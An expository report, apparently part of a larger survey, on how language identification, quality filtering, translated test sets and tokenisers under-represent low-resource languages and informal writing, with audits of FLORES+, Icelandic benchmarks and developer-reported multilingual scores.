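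Developers have a good reason to filter strictly. Suppose the web has 10 million pages in Spanish and 5,000 in Asturian, a related language of northern Spain. If a program mislabels just 0.1% of the Spanish pages as Asturian, the Asturian collection gains 10,000 Spanish pages and is at least two thirds Spanish. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers check random samples of HPLT documents in 23 languages. They estimate that 19% to 31% of HPLT's Asturian collection is in another language, often Spanish. The range is 66% to 75% for Bosnian, mostly because of Serbian text, and 4% to 11% for Yoruba.

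FineWeb2 has similar problems. It labels more than 500 million words as Middle High German, the German of roughly 1050 to 1500. That is nearly as many words as it has for Swahili, and most of them are probably mislabeled. Its word counts for Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic may also be wrong, since the varieties of Arabic are hard to tell apart.

To remove documents labeled with the wrong language, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in one language and uncommon in others. In roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words, and the researchers dropped those documents. In a check of three languages, this made the labels considerably more reliable. But the lists were too strict for some languages, including English-based pidgins, so the researchers made an exception for documents whose web address mentions the language or its country.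 This step could still remove text by people who spell the listed words differently, if the web address mentions neither.

### How well the labels work on real web text

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language labels are right on ordinary web pages. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, went through text from Common Crawl and an older web collection and marked the parts in languages they knew. This produced 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have at least 100 lines. The researchers tested eight identification programs on these lines and on five other test sets, including FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences. The table shows each program's average F1 across the languages it supports, with every language weighted equally.

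| Program | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 |

All eight programs do worse on web text, and GlotLID, the best on clean sentences, loses 28 points. CLD2, a 2013 program trained on web pages, scores highest on web text, although it supports fewer of the languages than GlotLID.

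The drop reflects more than informal language. Web pages contain many fragments, and some of GlotLID's mistakes are on text that hardly belongs to any language. It labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the English title of a piano quartet as Afrikaans. Some answers may also count as wrong only because the codes differ, such as when a volunteer chose "Arabic" and the program chose "Standard Arabic". GlotLID's two averages also cover different sets of languages, 204 on FLORES+ and 96 on CommonLID.

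An opposite bias can make the programs look more accurate than they are. The researchers used existing programs to find candidate text in each language, because volunteers could hardly search the whole web. Volunteers never saw dialect posts that no program recognised, so the test leaves out some of the programs' worst failures.

People don't always agree on the labels either. Volunteers gave conflicting labels to 2,137 of the 67,625 lines that more than one person had marked, and 1,218 of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. A written sentence can be acceptable in both Standard Arabic and a dialect, which a single label can't record.

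In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID scored 85.8 on a separate social-media set, about 11 points below its score on clean sentences. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) found a bigger difference in *DIVERS-Bench*, which tested eight programs on clean translated sentences, tweets, children's stories and two other sources. GlotLID scored 95.7 on clean sentences and 71.8 on tweets. These scores count only languages it supports, and the tweets were in languages with at least a fair amount of data, so neither missing labels nor a general lack of training text explains the drop.

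In the same study, GlotLID scored only 64.6 on SMOL, a set of translations into less common languages, mostly because the test included languages it has no label for. When Ojo and colleagues left those languages out, its score rose to 87.1. On children's stories, GlotLID scored 90.3 even with unsupported languages included.

Mixed-language text was the hardest to identify. Ojo and colleagues collected sentences in ten language pairs, such as Basque with Spanish and English with Malayalam, and checked whether a language identification program's two most probable labels were the two languages in the sentence. For most pairs and programs this almost never happened, and the best result was OpenLID's 16% on Basque and Spanish. The programs identified one of the two languages much more often than both, and it tended to be the dominant one, such as English.

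A text that mixes languages may be kept but filed under only one of them. FineWeb2 starts from pages that an earlier program did not confidently label as English, so a comment that mixes Nigerian Pidgin with a lot of English may have gone to the English set. A model that trains on both sets still learns from that comment. Counts of text per language can therefore make informal writing look scarcer than it is.

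Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested GPT-5 as an alternative to these small programs for labelling such text. It scored close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). The comparison favours GlotLID, since part of the test text came from the Bible, which is also GlotLID's main training source for many small languages. Newer models may well do better, but running one over billions of pages would be expensive.

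### Filtering for quality

Once a text has the right label, it has to pass a quality filter. Many filters measure how similar a text is to Wikipedia or another source that developers trust. One method is to train a classifier to distinguish text in the trusted source from random web pages. The classifier estimates the probability that a new text belongs with the trusted source, and developers keep the texts with high scores or make them more likely to be selected.

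The other common method uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a small language model that has learned only from Wikipedia. For a text of N words, where p(i) is the probability the model gives to word i after seeing the words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i) )

If the model gives every word in a ten-word sentence a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If the writer spells two of the words in a way that is rare on Wikipedia, and the model gives each of those two a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 400. The sentence then looks much less like Wikipedia, even though its meaning hasn't changed. In practice the effect also depends on tokenisation, the way a program splits words into pieces.

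Wenzek and colleagues (2020), who used this method to build the multilingual collection CCNet, found that some valid text, including blog comments in a style close to speech, scored badly because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. They kept it. CCNet sorts documents into three bands by perplexity and lets users choose which to include. The comments are lost only if a later developer takes just the best-scoring band.

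The main audits of what quality filters remove cover English text. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested the filter behind OpenAI's GPT-3 on articles from high school newspapers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result: the filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. All the articles were written by students for the same kind of publication, so differences in genre, such as between newspapers and chat, are unlikely to explain the result.

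*AboutMe* covers far more text and is partly reassuring. Lucy and colleagues used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who ran each site, then applied ten quality and language filters to a page from each. Organisations did worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they can pay editors. A widely used set of simple rules, developed for Google DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Almost all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages were often shorter and more repetitive, with more symbols and numbers.

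So quality filters keep some text that no editor has checked. But someone who writes a biography for their own website probably writes more carefully than someone who leaves a comment, and the sample included only pages that a program had already labelled as probably English. The filters also removed more English pages from Asia. One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Product listings, foreign names and pages that include a second language account for some of this difference.

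*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked at one variety, African American Language, in 12 mostly English training sets. A classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the set, and in only 0.0009% of documents in a set that selects strictly for educational content. Most of the 16 filters tested were more likely to keep mainstream American English than African American Language. The researchers also compared versions of the C4 collection with and without filtering by a list of banned words. Based on their counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had marked as African American Language.

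The classifier is not very accurate, though. Native speakers who read samples of the documents it had marked found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The real share of African American Language is therefore even smaller, unless the classifier also missed a lot of it, and the 37% is less certain. Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the C4 texts in the variety may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, for instance because they reinforce stereotypes, so keeping everything would not represent its speakers well.

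Small languages could lose more of their text to filtering than English does, because their filters are based on a narrower range of text. Penedo and colleagues apply rules on features such as word length and whether lines end in punctuation, with limits adjusted for each language. For one group of rules, they set each limit at the point where it would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. If a language has no Wikipedia, they use GlotLID's training text, which for many small languages is mostly religious. They also require a text to contain at least two very common words from a list based on similar sources, so a short Luxembourgish comment with *öng* instead of *eng* has one fewer chance to match.

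This filtering improved benchmark scores in all nine languages tested, from French to Telugu, which is good evidence that it removes a lot of rubbish. The benchmarks tested reading comprehension, general knowledge and similar skills, so they don't measure whether the models also got worse at reading comments.

### How the losses multiply

Even moderate losses add up when a text has to pass several steps. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 documents in a small language, half formal and half informal, and that these invented percentages pass each step:

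| | Documents at the start | Pass language identification | Pass the quality filter | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 500 | 95% | 90% | 427.5 |
| Informal | 500 | 60% | 50% | 150 |

Informal text falls from 50% of the collection to about 26%. Neither step removes all of it, and each might look acceptable on its own. If informal text had started at 20%, it would have ended at about 8%.

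The calculation assumes that 50% is the pass rate among informal documents that have already passed language identification. If a developer measured both rates on the original documents, the answer would depend on how many documents fail both steps. The same odd spelling may well make a document fail both. If every informal document that failed the first step would also have failed the second, 250 would survive instead of 150. If the same were true of formal documents, informal text would make up about 36% of the result. In the worst case, where no informal document would fail both steps, only 50 would survive. Multiplying separately measured rates can therefore make the loss look larger or smaller than it is.

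The number of informal documents left after filtering matters as well as their percentage. If 26% of documents are informal, a language with billions of words online still has plenty of informal text to learn from, but each of the hundreds of FineWeb2 collections with 100 documents or fewer would have at most 26 informal documents.

### What the leading laboratories train on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the mix of text behind their current models, so public collections are only a proxy for it. When Lucy and colleagues tried to reproduce filters, they found that the documentation for prominent commercial models was often too thin. The companies may license books and archives, transcribe speech or use better filters than the public ones. They may also generate text, as Oepen and colleagues openly do by machine-translating high-quality English documents into languages with little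 text of their own. This adds a lot of words, but probably very little dialect or slang.

Public text collections can be a poor guide to how well a finished model does in a language. Yoruba is not among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, yet Claude Fable 5.2's Global-MMLU score in Yoruba is close to its English score. Anthropic may have far more Yoruba text than the public collections do, or the model may transfer most of what it needs from English. Outsiders can't tell which. The difference matters for informal Yoruba, because knowledge of science and history transfers from English much more easily than knowledge of how people in Lagos or Ibadan write to their friends.

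## How test sets for small languages are built and where they go wrong

Tests in other languages are often translated from English. Uppadhyay and colleagues split their 51 benchmarks into 242 datasets and classified each language in each dataset. They found that 56% of these cases were translations from English, 8% were partly adapted translations, and 36% were originally written in the language. The 36% figure may be a little high, because they count IrokoBench, a suite for African languages, as original although people translated it from English tests.

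Developers usually build a test set for a small language in one of four ways. They pay professionals to translate English sentences, run an English exam through a translation program, have a language model write questions about Wikipedia articles in the language, or ask native speakers to write the items, as researchers have done for Iraqi Arabic. Translation lets developers use one set of English items for a hundred languages, and the shared content makes the languages easier to compare. But the translated items keep the topics of the English originals, and the translator chooses which variety of the language to use, normally the written standard.

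### Sentences translated by professionals

The best-known set of translated sentences, FLORES+, grew out of FLORES-101. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe how they built FLORES-101 in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They took 3,001 sentences from 842 English articles, in roughly equal parts from Wikinews, Wikivoyage (a travel guide) and Wikijunior (a series of nonfiction books for children). The sentences average 21 words, and about half are on travel. Staff picked a few consecutive sentences from each article and avoided passages with very short or malformed ones. This rule alone makes the test unlike chat messages, where short and malformed sentences are common.

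An agency then translated the sentences into each language. A program checked the results, a different agency rated them, and poor translations went back to the first agency. The most significant problem the program found was that translators had copied from online translation engines, which the guidelines forbade. Measures like BLEU reward wording similar to the reference translation, so an engine has an unfair advantage if the reference was copied from its output. The researchers rejected translations that looked too much like an engine's. Small languages also have so few professional translators that one person's weak grammar or local conventions can affect a whole test set.

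Meta's No Language Left Behind project extended the FLORES collection to 200 languages in 2022, and other groups have since added languages such as Erzya and Tuvan. Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in 122 language varieties, reuses passages from FLORES, so it covers the same topics and can contain the same translation errors.

Even a correct translation can contain translationese, which is unnatural wording shaped by the source language, such as one long English-style sentence where three short ones would be normal. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged the risk but guessed that the effect was marginal for low-resource languages, because translation systems still made many severe mistakes in them. That was reasonable in 2021, but it is less convincing for a language that systems now translate well, since awkward reference translations then account for more of the remaining errors. Translationese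 may also make it easier to translate FLORES+ into English, because the system's input was itself translated from English and is probably easier to handle than text a speaker composed freely.

### Checking FLORES+ in four languages

FLORES's developers report a translation quality score above 90%. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Languages Still Left Behind* by asking one native speaker of each of four languages to compare the first 50 sentences of a FLORES+ set with the English. They had planned to cover more sentences, but the technical English slowed the work.

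| Language | Correct translations, out of 50 | Translations with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% |

The quality score gives each sentence three points if it is correct, two if it has minor errors, one if it has major errors, and none if it has critical errors. The total is expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Taguchi and colleagues had to devise this formula because Goyal and colleagues had not published theirs in detail, so the scores can't be compared directly with the original 90%. When Taguchi and colleagues instead counted weighted errors per word, Asante Twi scored 94% and Jinghpaw 71%.

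When a language has only one annotator, nobody knows whether other speakers would agree with that person's judgments. The South Azerbaijani annotator marked spelling errors in 29 sentences and reported one recurring cause, the lack of an invisible character that keeps two letters apart in the Arabic script. The researchers note that written South Azerbaijani varies on this point, so another speaker might have accepted some of these sentences. The Jinghpaw errors are harder to explain as differences in preference. The annotator found mistranslations in 22 sentences and missing information in 20. In the English version of one sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, translated back into English, unnamed people tell others to organise the houses that blocked the way.

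Some of the difficulty comes from English terms with no established equivalent in the target language. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no widely accepted word for a goal in football or a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring, since the region doesn't have four seasons. A translator has to borrow or invent a word, and a system that makes a different but equally sensible choice loses BLEU points. Differences in register can also lower scores. The FLORES+ translators put every Japanese sentence in the polite register, which suits conversation and television news, but books and newspapers mostly use a neutral register. A system that translated a news article the way a Japanese newspaper would write it would match fewer words of the reference.

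Taguchi and colleagues also tested whether a program could earn points just by copying names. They used GPT-4o to pick out the names in each English sentence, then submitted those names as the translation, followed by the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid BLEU's penalty for short output. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, the average score was 0.29 on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, which the formula in their appendix follows. That is far below the 14 or so points that a real system gets on Jinghpaw, though they call such scores non-trivial.

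But the padding makes the result hard to interpret. If two names are correct in a 52-word output, fewer than 4% of its words match, however useful those names would be in a real translation. Scoring real translations with and without their names would better show how much the names contribute.

### One translation model on three Jinghpaw tests

A more informative experiment in the same study compares FLORES+ with other kinds of Jinghpaw text. Taguchi and colleagues tested NLLB-1.3B, a translation model from the project that built FLORES-200, on 1,011 FLORES+ sentences, 743 sentences from folktales and other narratives, and 222 sentences of dialogue from a language textbook. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. For this they had 38,113 other sentences from the narrative collection, 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary, and 121,081 sentence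 pairs that remained after they filtered about a million from the NLLB project's own data. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Text used for fine-tuning | FLORES+ | Narratives | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.95 | 2.29 | 16.66 |
| Dictionary | 10.90 | 4.23 | 24.57 |
| Narratives | 5.48 | 12.95 | 18.09 |
| Narratives and dictionary | 5.41 | 12.95 | 23.49 |
| Narratives, dictionary and NLLB data | 4.87 | 13.40 | 22.44 |

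Fine-tuning on narratives and dictionary examples raised the dialogue score from 16.66 to 23.49 and cut the FLORES+ score from 13.95 to 5.41. A developer who relied on FLORES+ alone would pick the original model, which is worse at dialogues and much worse at stories. For translation into Jinghpaw, the same fine-tuning raised the dialogue score from 16.95 to 22.75 and cut the FLORES+ score from 10.97 to 3.74.

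The original model's highest BLEU score was on dialogues, so it didn't simply do well on formal text and badly on informal text. But BLEU scores on different test sets aren't comparable, so this doesn't show that dialogues were easiest for it.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a translation has the right length and that each of its words matches the reference with probability q, independently of the others. A run of n words then matches with probability q to the power n, and BLEU is the geometric mean for runs of one to four words:

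BLEU = 100 × (q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = 100 × q^2.5

Two equally good translations can get very different BLEU scores on different tests, because some sentences leave a translator more choice of words than others. A good translation of "Where are you going?" will probably match the reference. A 25-word sentence about a court case has many good translations, and any one of them may share only 60% of its words with the reference. BLEU is 57 when q, the share of words that match, is 0.8, but 28 when q is 0.6. Scores in the table are therefore safe to compare only down each column, where the test stays the same and the training changes.

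The narrative test comes from the same collection as the narrative training text, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The dialogues come from a separate textbook, so improvement on them is better evidence. But Keita Kurabe, one of the researchers, compiled the narratives, the dictionary and the textbook, so all three may share spelling conventions and a style of English translation. The dialogue test also has only 222 sentences, so small differences between the fine-tuned versions mean little. Dictionary examples alone helped the 1.3B model most on dialogues, whereas a smaller NLLB model gained more from the narratives.

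The drop on FLORES+ probably has different causes in the two directions. When the model translates into English, the references are the original English sentences, so any faults are in the Jinghpaw input. The fine-tuned model may have lost some news and travel vocabulary, or become worse at interpreting the kind of Jinghpaw that FLORES+ contains. When it translates into Jinghpaw, the references are the flawed Jinghpaw sentences, so a better translation can get a lower score because it doesn't repeat their mistakes.

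### The Icelandic audit

Translated exams and generated questions have been checked less than FLORES+, partly because they are cheap to make in bulk. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) audited the tests behind two public rankings of language models in Icelandic. The company Miðeind runs one, which compares 59 models. The other is part of EuroEval, a project covering 18 European languages.

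Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled a random sample of about a tenth of each of 12 datasets, up to 250 items per dataset. They marked each item as valid, flawed (with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary) or severely flawed (for example, because the answer was wrong or the text was clearly a poor machine translation). They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The table shows seven datasets whose results they describe in words or figures.

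| Dataset | How developers made it | Items checked | Finding | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-IS (common sense) | human translation, adapted to Iceland | 109 | none severely flawed | 0.54 |
| ARC, Miðeind's version (school science) | machine translation with localised names | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
| Belebele-IS (reading) | human translation, according to its developers | 90 | rather few valid | 0.49 |
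| MultiWikiQA-IS (questions on Wikipedia) | language model | 250 | less than half valid | 0.71 |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | machine translation | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
| MMLU-IS (general knowledge) | machine translation | 28 | less than 10% valid | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag-IS (completing a text) | machine translation | 250 | none valid | 0.22 |

No rater marked any HellaSwag-IS item as valid. They disagreed only about how bad the items were, so the low agreement is less of a problem than it looks. The figure for MMLU-IS is much less reliable because it is based on 28 items and agreement was weak.

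Human checking seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. GPT-4o wrote the questions for the IcelandicQA dataset from Wikipedia articles, and people then corrected them. The result was much better than MultiWikiQA-IS, which nobody had corrected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, yet 55% of the items were valid in one and 20% in the other. In a 2024 translation contest, human raters gave that model's English-to-Icelandic translations 81.9 points out of 100, compared with 93.1 for human translators. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but developers keep using old test sets for years.

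In one question in Miðeind's version of ARC, the translation model changed Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson, presumably because it had instructions to use Icelandic names. A question in EuroEval's version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times, although EuroEval's software has a check meant to remove such items before testing. A question in MultiWikiQA-IS asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, but its source article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and never mentions a Sigurjón. The answer marked correct is Salvör's parents.

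The most telling error is in an Icelandic item in Belebele, where the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, even though the other possible answers are also countries or other political entities. Belebele's developers state that they used no machine translation and relied only on experts fluent in English and the target language, but the auditors conclude that the translators must have used a translation program at least some of the time. Goyal and colleagues caught translators doing the same for FLORES-101, so a dataset whose developers call it human-translated may still be partly machine-translated.

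Original Icelandic text doesn't guarantee a good test either. ScaLA takes Icelandic sentences, mostly from speeches in parliament, and makes the supposedly ungrammatical half of the test by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. A model has to say which sentences are grammatical. Some sentences are still grammatical after losing a word, and some that count as correct have a note from the transcript, such as "Speaker rings", in the middle. The developer had checked the method only on a sample of Danish.

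Ingimundarson and colleagues object to errors that no native speaker would make, but not to every departure from the standard. They point out that people make spelling mistakes when they type questions, and that such mistakes needn't spoil a test of question answering. Three things limit their results. They knew which datasets came from machines, which may have made them stricter. Their labels don't separate wrong answers from clumsy language, and they didn't measure how the flaws changed any model's score or rank.

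### How flawed items change a score

A wrong answer key usually lowers a model's score, because the model loses a point when it answers correctly. A model that understands the Belebele passage and rejects the bird as an answer, for example, is marked wrong. Flawed tests can therefore understate how well a model handles a language.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Let a be the model's true accuracy on four-option questions and k the share of items with a wrong key. If the wrong keys and the model's own mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the model matches a wrong key only when it happens to make the same mistake:

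score = (1 − k) × a + k × (1 − a) / 3

| True accuracy | Score if 10% of keys are wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.7% | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 46.7% | 3.3 points |

Wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, so they also make the gap between models look smaller. In this example, the gap shrinks from 45 points to 39. Wrong keys distort comparisons between languages too. If the English version of the exam had correct keys and 10% of the Icelandic keys were wrong, a model that was 95% accurate in both languages would appear to be 9 points worse in Icelandic.

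Clumsy language has a less predictable effect on scores. Ingimundarson and colleagues note that a model may still make sense of a poor translation and answer correctly. The test then measures whether the model can decode bad Icelandic, possibly by guessing the original English. A garbled item could even be easier than a good one, for instance if the three wrong options are nonsense and the right one is intact.

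A model can also get a higher score because its training data included the test. For a translated exam, this can happen when the training data includes the English original, which is often widely available online. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on the English version of a test also got inflated scores on translations of it.

To check whether questions from nine datasets had leaked to seven recent models, researchers had a language model write nine paraphrases of each question. They then tested whether the models did better on the original wording, which would suggest that the models had memorised it. The test flagged 67.9% of the combinations of model and language on PAWS-X, an older test of recognising paraphrases, and 21.0% on AfriMGSM, which has maths problems in African languages. It flagged only 1.7% on Global-MMLU. Chance alone could produce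 about 5% at the statistical threshold used, so there is no sign that models had memorised that dataset's wording.

This is reassuring, but the method can miss answers memorized in English. It compares only how a model does on the original Yoruba question and on a paraphrase, and a model that remembers the answer from the English exam will probably do equally well on both. Uppadhyay and colleagues also warn that the method is less reliable in small languages, because the model that writes the paraphrases is worse at them. Results for FLORES differ widely between methods. Earlier checks using other methods had flagged all seven models they examined, while the paraphrase test flagged 1.2% of combinations.

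### What developers report for Yoruba and Swahili

On Global-MMLU, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba. Anthropic's other current models do a little worse. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 96.3% of its English score in Yoruba and 98.3% in Swahili, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93.6% and 96.9%. The scores exclude questions that went unanswered or that a safety filter blocked, up to 1.7% of the total. That is about as large as Fable 5.2's gap between Yoruba and English, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

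Anthropic doesn't say on this page who or what translated the questions. An older version of the page gave results for a set that professional translators had produced in 14 languages and OpenAI had distributed. The highest scores listed there were 78.9% for Yoruba and 89.5% for Swahili. Both the models and the test have changed since then, so the difference may not all be progress, but better translation alone is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 20 points in Yoruba.

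Fable 5.2's high Yoruba score also makes it unlikely that many of the Yoruba questions no longer have a correct answer in the key. If 10% of them had this fault and the English questions didn't, a model could hardly get above about 90% of its English score without having memorised the key. The high score doesn't show that the Yoruba is natural, because a model can answer questions written in stiff, English-sounding Yoruba just as well.

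Averages in system cards, the documents that developers publish with each model, can hide a poor result in a single language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU across 42 languages and gives no separate figure for Yoruba or Swahili. A drop from 94% to 60% in one of those 42 languages would lower the average by only 0.8 points.

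On the same card, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, an exam in ten Indian languages and English that tests knowledge of Indian culture. This result is harder to attribute to translation, because Uppadhyay and colleagues class MILU as natively written. Their paraphrase test also flagged none of the combinations on it. The strongest models are therefore very good at exams in these languages, even when the questions don't come from America. However, the result covers only exam questions, and the ten languages, which include Bengali, Marathi and Tamil, have far more written text than most.

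Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it was including multilingual results for the first time, to measure the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages.

For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and people it called language facilitators to build three tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. Two were translations of English tests, ARC-Easy on school science and TruthfulQA on common misconceptions, and the third was a new reading test. On one of these tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 27.3% in Yoruba, according to OpenAI. Developers could hardly have missed the 53-point gap between English and Yoruba. The best models have now nearly closed that gap on exams, so developers can no longer learn much from these tests about what is still missing.

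Many developers publish less than this. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. Three releases described a check for leaked test questions, all of them for models whose weights anyone can download. On a five-point scale for openness about training languages, test languages and leakage, downloadable models averaged 2.47 and closed ones 0.75.

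### Few tasks and hardly any safety tests

Most small languages don't have even a flawed exam. The 160 languages that Uppadhyay and colleagues count in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for only a few types of task. Many languages appear in just one dataset, so their results depend on whatever errors it contains, and nobody can check them against another test. The researchers put the share of such languages at 36%, but their own count of 48 out of 219 gives 22%.

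Evaluators also have trouble finding out whose language the items represent. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks give details such as the origin or education of the people who wrote or labelled the items. Without these details, an evaluator can't tell whether one translator from the capital wrote every sentence or people from several regions and age groups contributed. An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of speakers can't work out how much to correct the score.

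Safety tests, which check for things like abusive output or help with dangerous requests, are the rarest. Across all 242 datasets, Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 combinations of a dataset and a language that tested safety, almost all of them for languages with more data. Safety, coding and following instructions each made up about 1% of the few tests that exist for class 0 languages. Safety's share was 7% for the ten languages in class 5 and 9% for those in class 4.

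Developers' published testing does little to fill this gap. They reported safety results in more than one language for only four of the 23 releases: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the rest, they either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

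## Spelling, script and mixed-language writing

Test sets for low-resource languages mostly leave out improvised spelling, romanised text and text that mixes languages, but models handle some of this writing surprisingly well. When models fail, researchers often suspect the tokeniser, which splits text into units the model can process.

### How a tokeniser splits a word

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the model a number for each one. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often, and joins them into a new token. It then counts again and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, it applies the same joins in the same order. Frequent words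 end up as one token, while rare words stay split into several.

The Hindi word for "not" is नहीं. People often leave out the dot and write नही, and in Latin letters they may type *nahi* or *nhi*. Suppose a tokeniser's sample contained plenty of edited Hindi and English but few of these other spellings. With an invented vocabulary of this kind, the split could look like this:

| Written form | Pieces | Number of pieces |
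|---|---|---|
| नहीं (standard) | नहीं | 1 |
| नही (without the dot) | न + ही | 2 |
| nahi | na + hi | 2 |
| nhi | n + hi | 2 |

The standard form has its own number, which appears in a great many of the model's training sentences. The second form contains ही, which is also a Hindi word meaning "only", and both Latin forms contain *hi*, an English greeting. The model can still learn that these combinations mean "not", but only if they appear often enough in its training text.

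Real tokenisers behave similarly. Platzgummer and colleagues compared how BERT, an older English model, splits the English and Irish words for "tokenisation". It splits *tokenization* into *token* + *ization*, a sensible stem and ending. It splits the Irish *ionchomharthú* into *ion* + *cho* + *m* + *hart* + *hú*, although the word's meaningful parts are *ion*, *chomh*, *arth* and *ú*. These breaks separate *mh* and *th*, which are single units in Irish spelling. Poor Irish splits are unsurprising from an English tokeniser, but the researchers report similar results for newer ones.

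*TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokeniser choice, gives examples of how tokenisers split mistyped text. GPT-2's tokeniser keeps *doctor* whole but splits *doctro* into *doct* + *ro*. Multilingual BERT's tokeniser produces one piece per word for the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), but if the space is typed one letter too late, as in *güns ayısı*, it produces four pieces: *gün*, *s*, *ay* and *ısı*. GPT-4o's tokeniser produces four pieces in both cases, but the pieces differ, and one of the new ones, *ay*, is the Turkish word for "moon". A typing error can therefore make an important change to a model's input without changing the number of tokens.

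### What extra tokens cost

Providers usually charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that Odia, a language of eastern India, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. Hindi takes more than four times as many. Script predicted these differences better than the amount of available data did, and Hindi takes far more tokens than many smaller languages that use the Latin alphabet.

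Typing in Latin letters can avoid much of this overhead, depending on the tokeniser. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared the two scripts using Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages and the same text written out in Latin letters by native speakers.

| Tokeniser | Tokens in Latin letters for each token in native script |
|---|---|
| cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokeniser | 0.25 to 0.53 |
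| Qwen2.5 | 0.28 to 0.75 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B, built for Indian languages | 1.09 to 1.37 (Sindhi 0.92) |
| Sarvam-1, built for Indian languages | 1.55 to 1.86 |

Sarvam-1 was the most efficient tokeniser for Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, and the least efficient for romanised text. A developer who compared tokenisers only on native script would pick the least efficient one for users who type in Latin letters.

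*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the same weakness in another tokeniser built for Indian languages. Across eight languages, romanised text took an average of 1.84 times as many tokens as native script. Tamil rose from 2.31 tokens per word to 5.96. At those rates, a model with a 100,000-token limit could read about 43,000 Tamil words in native script but only about 17,000 in Latin letters. Both studies used careful transliteration, though, so casual messages may split into tokens differently.

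### Whether splitting causes mistakes

The effect on accuracy is harder to establish than the effect on cost. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when the tokeniser keeps every input word whole. In one example, a model corrected its answer to a question about ostriches after the researchers replaced *bury* with *hide*. But most words that stay whole are common, and text made up of common words is probably easier anyway.

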